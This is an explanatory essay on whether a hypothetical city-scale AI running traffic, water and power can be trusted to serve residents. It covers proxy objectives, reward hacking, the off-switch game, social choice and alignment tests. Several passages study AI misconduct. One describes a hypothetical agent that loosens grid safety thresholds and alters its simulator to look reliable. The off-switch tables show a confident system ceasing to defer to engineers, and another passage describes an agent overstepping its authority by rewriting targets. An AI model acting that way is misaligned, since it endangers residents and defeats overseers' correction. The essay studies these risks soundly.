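# Trusting a city-scale AI to understand human interests, and how that trust could be assessed

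## What a city-scale AI would do, and what trusting it would mean

A city-scale AI is an AI system, or a linked set of them, whose decisions affect most residents of a city through shared services such as roads, water, power or benefits. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) dates rule-based systems for planning and traffic to the early 1980s. Cities worldwide adopted two of them, SCOOT and SCATS, which use sensor readings to adjust the timing of traffic signals. Later systems learned from data, and since 2022 researchers have begun to connect language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to city data and controls.

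The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that a failure could endanger lives and health and disrupt social and economic activity. But a system can run exactly as its engineers built it and still serve residents badly, if they gave it the wrong goal. A city that gives a system real power therefore has to ask both whether it will break down and whether it identifies what residents want and acts on it.

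### An example city

In a hypothetical city of one million people, one AI system times the traffic signals, sets the pressure in the water mains and, when the grid cannot meet demand, decides which districts lose power first. The city's figures are also hypothetical.

Running each service means choosing between residents' interests. A longer green phase on the main road speeds up traffic there but makes people wait longer to cross on foot. Lower water pressure reduces leaks and burst pipes but may leave the top floors of tall buildings without water. Suppose demand for power on a hot evening reaches 600 megawatts, supply is limited to 540, and each of the city's twenty districts draws 30. Two districts must then be without power at any given time. The system could rotate the cuts hourly, so that every district loses power for one hour in ten. It could exempt the districts with hospitals and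 rotate among the rest. Or it could cut power to the two districts where an outage would cost the local economy least, which might mean the same poor neighbourhoods lose power every time. All three plans close the 60-megawatt gap, and knowledge of electrical engineering isn't enough to choose between them.

The services also depend on one another. When a district loses power, its pumping stations and traffic signals stop working unless they have a backup supply, so decisions about power also affect water and roads.

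### Four levels of authority

How much such a system may do is its level of authority. The power shortage can illustrate all four levels.

| Level of authority | What the system may do | In the power shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Make recommendations to officials | The system ranks the districts; a duty engineer gives the order |
| Operate | Run a service towards targets that officials set | The council lays down equal hours for every district, hospitals exempt; the system switches the districts off and on |
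| Decide cases | Settle individual people's cases | A household with a home ventilator applies for exemption; the system grants or refuses it |
| Set targets | Choose the aims themselves | The system drops equal hours and adopts least economic loss |

A city can choose a different level for each service. In its basic form, the example system operates all three services to meet targets set by the council, but the city could instead let software run the signals and only advise on the power cuts.

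Engineers have long graded automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation descend from the same idea. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at the highest level, only an observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Authority is also separate from capability, so a council need not let a system run its water network just because the system has the skill to do so.

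Autonomy and authority still differ, for two reasons. First, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which in the example city is an engineer in the control room. A family on the ninth floor with no water made no request, so it has no role at any of the five levels. Second, a system can have a lot of autonomy but modest authority. A signal controller changes the lights all day without anyone approving each change, but it works towards a target that somebody else chose.

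### Narrow controllers and language model agents

Every AI system needs an objective, which *AI & Cities* (Koseki, Jameson and colleagues) describes as a human goal translated into a mathematical one. The method of translation depends on how engineers build the system.

A narrow controller handles one task. Some controllers follow fixed rules; others learn through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually favours the actions that bring more. For a road junction, engineers specify what the program can observe (the queue on each approach), what it can do (which approach gets the green light) and how to compute the reward. Han and colleagues report that the usual aims are shorter delays and shorter queues. If q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on are the numbers of vehicles waiting at successive moments, a typical reward makes the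 controller maximise

−(q₁ + γq₂ + γ²q₃ + …),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later queues less weight. That sum is the controller's whole goal. Pedestrians affect it only if engineers count them in q, so it is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what residents want.

A language model agent is a language model that can plan and act through software tools as well as produce text. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing, then refine it on examples of instructions and good responses. Next, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training steers the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Finally, engineers connect it to sensor feeds, databases and control commands, and give it a task in ordinary words, such as "keep the power cuts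 short and fair".

The agent's goal comes partly from the instruction and partly from tendencies it acquired in training, which aren't written in its code. Human ratings help shape those tendencies, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that training on such ratings treats all feedback the same, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

Han and colleagues expect language model agents to adapt better than learned controllers, which depend heavily on the environment they trained in and cope poorly with unexpected events. An agent can at least read a report that a sinkhole has opened outside the fire station, while a junction controller has no input for such a report. Infrastructure operators nonetheless use the two in different places. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025),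 which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other government bodies, predictive machine learning is typically used in the layers that run physical equipment, and language models are typically used in the business networks above. The guidance also notes that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler, an executive at the security vendor Darktrace Federal, said he read the guidance as urging caution about leaving safety decisions to language models.

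A likely design for the example city follows that division. Three narrow controllers run the signals, the pumps and the power switches. A language model agent above them reads weather forecasts, complaints and maintenance logs, and adjusts the controllers' settings. In this design, the agent can easily cross from one level of authority to another. If it has permission to rewrite the controllers' rewards, it can set targets, even if the council approved it only to operate services.

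### What "understands human interests" means

The claim that a system understands human interests runs together three questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Does the system know what people want?
2. Does it act on that knowledge?
3. Does it still do so in situations nobody foresaw?

Knowing what people want here means only giving correct answers about it. A language model might answer, when an official asks, that a district with many frail residents should keep its cooling in a heatwave, yet cut that district first when ordered to restore the grid as fast as possible. Conversely, a fixed rota written by a thoughtful engineer may serve the district well even though the rota contains no knowledge of anyone who lives there.

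According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, a trustworthy person must be both competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. The word "willing" fits software awkwardly, and the closest thing anyone can observe is reliable action.

Unforeseen situations need separate treatment because the usual sources of knowledge are lacking. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) observes that behaviour reveals people's preferences only about choices they actually face, so it is a poor guide to rare events such as emergencies, which may matter most. If a flood disables the main pumping station during a power shortage, the example city has no record of what residents would choose, and its controllers may never have been trained on that combination. Years of good service on ordinary days would be weak evidence of how well the controllers would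 handle it.

### Interests and wishes

The word "want" in those questions could refer to residents' interests, meaning what is good for them, or to their wishes, meaning what they say or show they want. On the evening of the shortage, nearly every household wishes to keep its air conditioning on but also has an interest in the grid not collapsing.

Gabriel separates six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind those instructions, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as the individual or society defines it. Instructions, intentions and revealed preferences are all wishes. They leave traces in complaints, votes, journeys and meter readings, which is their great advantage.

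People's expressed preferences are an unreliable guide to their interests. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or short-sightedness, and some wish harm on others. People may also lower their expectations after years of going without. Residents of a district that has had weak water pressure for twenty years may have stopped complaining, and a system that learned from complaints would then send the pressure elsewhere. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because many different goals can explain the same choice. A commuter who takes the ring road may be saving time, avoiding a toll or keeping away from a frightening junction, and traffic sensors can't distinguish between these reasons.

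The system should not pursue residents' interests and disregard their wishes. Gabriel finds a good deal in favour of interests: most people accept a core that includes health, security, nutrition and shelter, and he takes avoiding harm to human interests as a rough limit on acceptable AI. But that core also includes autonomy, so a system that overrules residents for their own good damages one of the interests it is supposed to serve. Interests also don't settle trade-offs between people. A power shortage mostly involves such trade-offs, because every district has an interest in keeping its electricity.

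*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a more workable view, in which preferences are evidence of people's underlying values and reasons but satisfying them is not itself the goal. A city-scale AI would then treat complaints and meter readings as evidence of what residents need, and weigh them alongside other evidence such as health records or inspections. When districts' needs conflict, somebody would still have to decide whose come first.

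### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. Either can exist without the other. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people rely on machines, uses "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the automation can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it.

In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a malfunctioning automated navigation system and did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefits. Either mistake could happen in the example city. Control-room staff might accept normal pressure readings from a broken sensor while upper floors had no water, or engineers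 might manually override a sound rotation plan and cut off some districts twice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. A resident can sensibly trust the example system to time the signals but not to choose who loses power, and a survey question about trust in "the city's AI" would combine those two answers into one. Many philosophers would add that trust involves more than reliance, since people who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it breaks but have not been betrayed. A council doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it is deciding how far to rely on the system.

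*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes that trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Under its test, trust is unwarranted if it would stay the same even if someone made the system less capable. Residents who trust the example system because they like the mayor would still trust it after a bad software update, so their trust is unwarranted even in a year when the system performs well.

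In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be for people to place and refuse trust intelligently, rather than for them to trust more. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she adds that polls about trust are useless for finding out whether placing it is a good idea.

### Where evidence could come from

Theory, simulations and experiments with language models can all help people judge whether to rely on a city-scale system. Theory can establish whether a system that runs a service well must understand residents' interests at all. Alignment tests use questions or trial situations to check whether a system pursues what people want from it, and researchers study formally how much good results can prove about situations outside the test. In a simulator, researchers can specify what the simulated residents need, give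 a controller a flawed version of those needs and measure the difference, including in emergencies that no city would stage. They can also compare a language model's answers about values with its actions when it runs a simulated town.

Deployed systems provide evidence from real streets and residents, mostly about the outcomes their operators chose to measure. Case reports show how automated authority failed in a particular place, though seldom how often such failures happen. Surveys and public deliberation show what residents want and how much they trust a system. They can also show that residents reject a target, but finding out whether the system would keep to a better one requires evidence of how it behaves.

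## Why skill at running a city does not show a grasp of residents' interests

A traffic-signal controller that shortens queues has shown that it can pursue the target its engineers set. That target may differ from the true objective, which is what the people served want from the system, even if nobody has written it down. If the target leaves out part of the true objective, a more skilful controller can do residents more harm. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a proxy objective, such as the engineers' target, in ways that lead to worse results on the true objective.

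### Objectives that leave something out

Suppose the example city has 12 units of effort to split among traffic flow, ambulance access and pedestrian safety. If these receive t, a and p units, the true value to residents is

√t + √a + √p.

The square roots mean that the first unit spent on anything does more good than the tenth. An even split of 4, 4 and 4 gives a true value of 6, the most that 12 units can achieve. Suppose the engineers have sensors for vehicles but none for people on foot, so they set the controller to maximise √t + √a. It does best by dividing the pedestrians' 4 units equally between the other two uses, which makes the split 6, 6 and 0. The proxy rises from 4 to 4.9, and the true value falls from 6 to 4.9.

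The harm may not appear at first. If the city starts with most of its effort on pedestrians, the same controller begins by helping:

| Traffic, ambulances, pedestrians | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

A trial that ended at the even split would correctly find that the controller had helped residents. But if the city then left it running, the controller would undo that benefit while the only number the engineers monitor kept improving.

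Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A designer gives a machine a fixed proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until it gets as close as it can to the proxy's maximum.

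Their first theorem holds that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, as happens to the pedestrians. How much this matters depends on how low that level is. If a national rule reserved 3 units for pedestrians, the controller would choose 4.5, 4.5 and 3, and the true value would be 5.97, almost the maximum.

The second theorem is more alarming. Under two further conditions, a machine optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something people value will eventually make them worse off, with no limit on how much. The first condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. To prove this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pick a level of true value, however low, and consider all the achievable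 states that reach it. The first condition guarantees that one of those states scores highest on the proxy. From there, the machine can still raise the proxy by taking a little from an omitted attribute and giving it to one the proxy includes. The proxy's maximum therefore lies outside the set, and a machine that gets close enough to that maximum must fall below the chosen level of true value.

The worked example doesn't meet the second condition, because effort can't go below zero. Real cities often differ from the model too. A signal controller has limited reach, so it may never get near its proxy's maximum. The model also assumes that every attribute competes for resources, but some improve together, as when slower traffic makes walking safer. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how much a particular city would lose. It does show that good results on the measured attributes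 are no evidence about the unmeasured ones, and that more powerful optimisation can worsen the effects of leaving attributes out. Researchers have also studied controllers with flawed goals in traffic and epidemic simulators.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant. In the example, the controller would have to leave the pedestrians' 4 units alone, so the even split would be its best option. But engineers would find this hard to enforce for attributes nobody has thought to list. The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. At the split of 5, 5 and 2, a little extra effort is worth over 50% more to pedestrians than to traffic or ambulances, so a review at that point should add pedestrians to the proxy. Improvement is guaranteed only if the machine wastes no resources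 and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and if people remain able to change the proxy.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's true objective a proxy would need before a highly capable agent could safely maximise it. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Their lower bound has the form

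information needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary goal, and it grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. A small p makes the requirement much larger because many safe outcomes will be unreachable, so the designer has to specify many alternatives.

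One illustration is a software agent that maintains the code for a power grid. It is scored on a proxy for reliability, based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross safety thresholds. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid now looks more reliable but faces a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger here comes from the agent's skill, since an incompetent agent would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

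The bound rests on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of any other. But anyone who knows that residents dislike a ten-hour blackout can work out that they would dislike an eleven-hour one. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that there could still be millions or billions of alternatives. This still assumes that the clusters are independent of one another, and people's values are probably more regular than that. The paper's other main theorem is more useful to a council. It shows that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information can still improve on the starting point if the agent's power to optimise is limited enough. That supports capping how far a controller may move from the existing signal plan or pressure schedule, even when its targets look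 sensible.

### Capability and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that capability and goals can vary independently. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes it as the idea that an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal, however trivial or bizarre. Bostrom's example is a superhumanly intelligent machine that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

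Engineers could train one junction controller to minimise the number of waiting vehicles and another to minimise the number of waiting vehicles and pedestrians. The two could use the same learning method and become equally good at their tasks, so their skill would not show which one takes pedestrians into account.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a system's capability alone does not show that it pursues what residents want. It doesn't imply that capable systems are hostile, that every combination of skill and goal is equally likely, or that developers cannot train a system to have both skill and the right goals. Because the thesis only concerns which combinations are possible, a council still needs to know how likely a system built in a particular way is to pursue what residents want. For a language model, that likelihood may depend on the vast amount of human writing in its training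 data.

### What language models learn from human writing

Early discussions of AI risk often featured a machine that took instructions too literally. In one story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish left out her safety, just as the junction controller's proxy left out pedestrians. Language models seem much better at filling in what an instruction leaves out. A chatbot asked to get someone out of a fire will usually assume that the person should survive.

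Matthew Barnett made this case in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He addressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its warnings about advanced AI, and separated three achievements:

- An AI can understand human values without revealing what it understands.
- People can have a function that reports openly how good or bad an outcome is.
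- An AI can care about the values, in the sense that it actually pursues them.

Barnett argued that MIRI had expected the second to be hard. He also argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to an average person's judgement when users asked it about outcomes in text. He did not claim that GPT-4 had achieved the third.

If Barnett is right, part of the problem of incomplete objectives becomes easier. Before the example city switched on its junction controller, an official could show the controller's reward to a language model and ask what the reward leaves out. The model would very likely mention pedestrians. This check would be useful even if nobody trusted the model to run the signals.

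The usual answer is that a system can understand what people value without acting on it. Barnett reports the view of Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger that the hard part was always making an AI pursue human values. He also quotes a comparison from a MIRI research agenda. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't turn them against contraception. Similarly, a system could accurately describe its designers' intentions even if its training had given it a different goal.

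Barnett and his critics therefore agree on more than their dispute suggests. They differ over how much of the original difficulty lay in stating human values and how much in getting a machine to follow them. Whichever side is right, a council still faces the difficulty of getting a machine to follow those values. Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally did what users intended. This is some evidence about how a machine acts, but following a chat user's request is much easier than rationing electricity among twenty districts.

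The gap in knowledge may not close completely either. A model's judgements can match an average person's on ordinary questions and still be wrong on strange ones. A controller that searches thousands of plans for the highest-rated one will tend to pick one whose rating is too high. General human concepts also don't supply local facts. A model may have learned that people on upper floors need water but have no data showing that the pump in a particular building failed last night.

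Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further than Barnett, arguing that language models don't separate knowledge from values at all. A model chooses each next fragment of text based on what people tend to write. He argues that because most authors want their readers' approval, the likely continuations are usually both factually correct and morally acceptable. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would not propose human bodies as raw material, because nothing in ordinary writing about factories makes that a likely continuation.

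Second, Heylighen argues that a planner trying to examine every possible course of action would never finish. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Humans and other animals narrow the search by attending to what matters to them, so their values help determine what they think about. Heylighen thinks language models have absorbed a version of this filter from human writing, and he concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

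Heylighen's argument is a good reason to doubt that a language model would pursue one bizarre goal regardless of the consequences, but a weaker reason to trust one with a city. Human writing contains plenty of fraud, neglect and excuses as well as moral advice, and conventional practice can be unfair. If officials have always restored power to wealthy districts first, a plausible plan may do the same. Heylighen acknowledges that a model may take unethical steps while trying to help, and that users can get around its safeguards. He also warns that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would bring back reward hacking. City operators are likely to want such measures, for example minutes of outage or litres of leakage. The narrow controllers in the example city learn from sensor readings and rewards, so his argument about human text doesn't cover them. Testing how closely a language model's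 actions follow its stated values requires experiments, including ones that put models in charge of simulated towns.

### Staying uncertain and deferring to people

If nobody can write down a complete objective, perhaps the system should not treat any written objective as final. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell bases a design on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

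A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the goal is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) quotes Russell's explanation: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that is uncertain about its goal can have a reason to allow itself to be switched off, because a person's decision to intervene suggests that its plan was bad.

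*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, models a robot whose goal is to benefit a human and which can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let the human decide. If u is the plan's value to the human and switching off is worth 0, acting at once has an expected value of E[u]. A rational human who knows u will allow the plan if u is positive and stop it if u is negative, so letting the human decide is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This is never less than either alternative.

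Suppose the system in the example city proposes to lower the water pressure overnight. It puts a 70% chance on the plan being worth +10 to residents, because leaks fall, and a 30% chance on its being worth −20, because people on upper floors need the water. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If a duty engineer always judges correctly, asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The advantage shrinks if the engineer makes mistakes, and disappears if the system is also confident enough:

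| System's confidence that the plan is good | Engineer's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 1 | 7 |
| 70% | 20% | 1 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 7.4 |

The table's last row illustrates a central objection. A system whose only goal is to benefit people will stop deferring to them once it is confident enough in its own judgment and treats them as fallible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in that case, the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty may not be enough, since the system in the last row stops deferring while still 5% unsure.

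Overruling the engineer can be the right choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell: when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. In the last row, residents would gain from a system that acted alone if its 95% estimate was accurate. If the true chance was 70%, the system would give up an expected 4.4 for an expected 1. A city would therefore need to check the system's confidence against results. About 95 in 100 of the plans it rates as 95% likely to help should do so.

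Unequal information creates another difficulty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI that may each see only part of the situation. The AI can always defer to a perfectly rational human who sees everything, but it need never defer if it sees everything itself. Simple attempts to encourage deference, such as giving the human more information, may backfire. This matters for a city-scale system, which might read thousands of sensors while the engineer sees a summary on one screen. A city would want such a system partly because it can process more information than the city's staff can, but that advantage also gives the system less reason to defer to them.

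Russell's proposal still improves on a fixed objective, since it gives the machine a reason to accept correction. But a council shouldn't rely on that reason alone when it can install manual switches that the software cannot control. It also shouldn't take deference as proof of understanding, because a system that had no information about residents would be very uncertain and might refer every decision to the control room.

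The basic game also has only one human. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions a second human as a possible complication, but the example city has a million residents. The duty engineer who controls the off switch might reject a plan that helped most residents because it meant extra work for the night shift. Even an engineer who wanted only to serve residents would have to choose among them when their interests conflicted.

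### Whose interests count

Consider three districts and the three plans for the power shortage: rotate the cuts equally, exempt districts with hospitals, or cut power where it costs the economy least. Harbour is poor and has no hospital. Hill has the main hospital and busy shops. Centre has offices but no hospital. Their rankings might be as follows:

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
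|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Rotation | Exemption | Least loss |
| Hill | Exemption | Least loss | Rotation |
| Centre | Least loss | Rotation | Exemption |

If each district has one vote, rotation beats exemption by two to one, because Harbour and Centre prefer it. Exemption beats least loss by two to one, and least loss beats rotation by two to one. Each district ranks the options consistently, but whichever option is chosen, most districts prefer another, so "do what most districts want" does not settle which to choose.

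A council could vote on two plans first, then put the winner against the third. If it starts with rotation and exemption, least loss wins. If it starts with exemption and least loss, rotation wins. If it starts with least loss and rotation, exemption wins. An AI system allowed only to set the agenda could therefore choose the result.

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, trace the modern field to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow looked for a method that turns people's rankings into one social ranking and meets these conditions:

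- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on their views of any third option.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all of these conditions. A dictatorship here means that one person's preference between any two options becomes society's, whatever everyone else prefers.

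The theorem rules out a perfect method of that kind, however intelligent the AI system is. It still allows reasonable methods that relax one of the conditions, and most voting reformers would give up the last one. The theorem also concerns rankings, which show what people prefer but not how strongly. A city could instead try to measure how badly each plan would hurt each household, but somebody would then have to decide how an hour without power for a person on a home ventilator compares with an hour without power for an office.

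The choice of voting method can determine the winner even when every ballot stays the same. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Under the Borda count, which awards 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Ranked pairs resolves this cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

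Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers already face this problem and often settle it without saying so. When people with different values rate a language model's answers, standard training combines their ratings into a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each answer separately. A Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

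Scoring plans by rank also makes the result depend on how many versions of a plan are on the list. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer rotation to least loss. With only those two plans, rotation wins. Then someone adds a slightly worse copy of least loss, which everybody ranks just below the original. With three plans, each resident gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Rotation gets 120 points from its 60 supporters. Least loss gets 60 points from those same residents and 80 from the other 40, so it wins with 140. A language model can easily produce ten wordings of the same plan, so a system that drafts the options for residents to compare could change the outcome unintentionally.

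Conitzer and colleagues propose making the method explicit instead. A panel could rank the possible answers, and a chosen voting rule could combine the rankings before training begins. Or developers could model how different kinds of people would rate each answer, then combine the predictions for a sample that represents everyone affected. They expect such methods to be fairer, overlook less and be more widely accepted. In the example city, an explicit rule would also let residents see and challenge how the council had weighed Harbour against Centre.

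Social choice theory can't settle which rule the council should adopt, and under every reasonable rule people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it 6 and the third thinks it deserves 3, so the average is 5. By reporting 0, the third person lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median would stay at 6 either way, so using it would defeat that tactic. Districts could exaggerate the harm from a power cut in the same way.

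Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AI systems, one for each group, where people disagree deeply. That might work for chatbots or for a city's advice to individual households. But Harbour, Hill and Centre share one grid, so a single plan has to cover all three when power is short.

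## What an alignment test can prove

Once the council in the example city has settled its priorities with an explicit voting rule, it needs an alignment test to check that the AI system pursues them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare the ideal test to a driving test, a short exam that a person could give to any system and that only a system with the right values would pass. They prove that such exams exist under certain conditions, but a city would struggle to meet most of those conditions.

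### What counts as a pass

The proof starts from a reward function R, which scores how good each situation is for the people the system serves. R stands for the true objective. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and its value V(s) is the total reward it can expect to collect from situation s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ as in the junction controller's reward. A policy is ε-aligned (epsilon-aligned) if

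V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s,

where V*(s) is the value of the best possible policy. If ε is 0, the system must do as well as any system could, from every starting point. If ε is 2, it may fall short by up to 2. The condition covers rare situations as well as common ones. A power controller that handles ordinary evenings perfectly but loses 10 points of value in a flood is not 2-aligned, even if floods come once in fifty years.

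Brown and colleagues also limit two kinds of error: false passes, where a system outside the tolerance ε passes the test, and false failures, where a system within it fails. The tester chooses the highest acceptable probability of each, then looks for the shortest test that stays within both limits for every system that might take it. A city would probably accept more false failures than false passes, since a false failure causes a delay and a false pass could leave residents without water.

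The next step is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each feature φ is a property of the situation, such as commuter time saved, and each weight w is the importance of that feature. An aligned system only needs weights that make it choose actions the city would also rate as best. Its weights can therefore differ from the city's, and there is usually a region of acceptable weights.

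To find that region, take a situation in which action a is best for the city and action b is worse. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be lists of the total features that would follow from each action. A system with weights w′ prefers a if

w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0,

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. With two features, the weights that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a straight line. With three, they lie on one side of a plane, and the general name for such a region is a half-space. Every pair of a best and a worse action gives another half-space. Brown and colleagues prove that a system whose weights lie in all of them at once is exactly aligned, provided it acts rationally on those weights. Many of the conditions turn out to be redundant, and removing them keeps the test short.

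The sign has to be "greater than", not "greater than or equal to", because a system with all its weights at zero is indifferent between every pair of actions. Such a system rates the city's best policy as optimal, but it rates the worst possible policy as optimal too.

### A test with two questions

Suppose the city gives each unit of commuter time saved a weight of 1 and each unit of ambulance time saved a weight of 5. A tester asks the system to choose between saving 1 unit of ambulance time and 3 units of commuter time. The city would choose the ambulances, because 5 is more than 3. If the tester raises the commuters' saving to 8 units, the city would choose the commuters.

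If the system weights commuter time by c and ambulance time by a, it agrees with the city on both questions when 3c < a < 8c.

| System's weights (c, a) | 1 ambulance unit or 3 commuter units | 1 ambulance unit or 8 commuter units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | Ambulance, as the city would | Commuter, as the city would | Pass |
| (1, 2) | Commuter | Commuter, as the city would | Fail |
| (1, 9) | Ambulance, as the city would | Ambulance | Fail |
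| (0, 0) | No preference | No preference | Fail |

On a graph, the weights that pass the test fill the wedge between the lines a = 3c and a = 8c. The weights (2, 8) pass just as (1, 4) does, because doubling both weights changes none of the system's choices.

The system with weights (1, 4) passes even though its weights differ from the city's. Whether the difference matters depends on which plans are available. If none of them trades ambulance time for commuter time at a rate between 3 and 8, every system in the wedge chooses as the city would, and the test proves exact alignment. But if a plan saves one unit of ambulance time and adds 4.5 units of commuter time, the city would gain 0.5 by accepting it, and the (1, 4) system would reject it. A passing system with an ambulance weight close to 8 could do worse, accepting almost 8 extra units of commuter time to save a unit of ambulance time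 that the city values at 5.

The tester could instead ask about rates of 4.5 and 5.5, which would limit the loss to 0.5 per unit of ambulance time. The (1, 4) system would then fail. Even a small loss at each step may exceed the tolerance, because V counts the whole future. With γ at 0.99, losing 0.5 at every step adds up to 50.

Now suppose residents also value quiet at night, with a weight of 2 for each unit of noise avoided, and the test leaves this out. Both questions compare plans with equal noise. If the system's weight on quiet is n, the two conditions are

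−3c + a + 0n > 0 and 8c − a + 0n > 0.

Because n is multiplied by zero, its value doesn't affect the result. Systems with weights (1, 4, 0) and (1, 4, −10) therefore both pass, although the second would favour noisier plans. The (1, 4, 0) system would adopt a plan that sends lorries past bedrooms at night, saving 1 unit of commuter time and adding 10 units of noise, even though residents would lose 19 overall.

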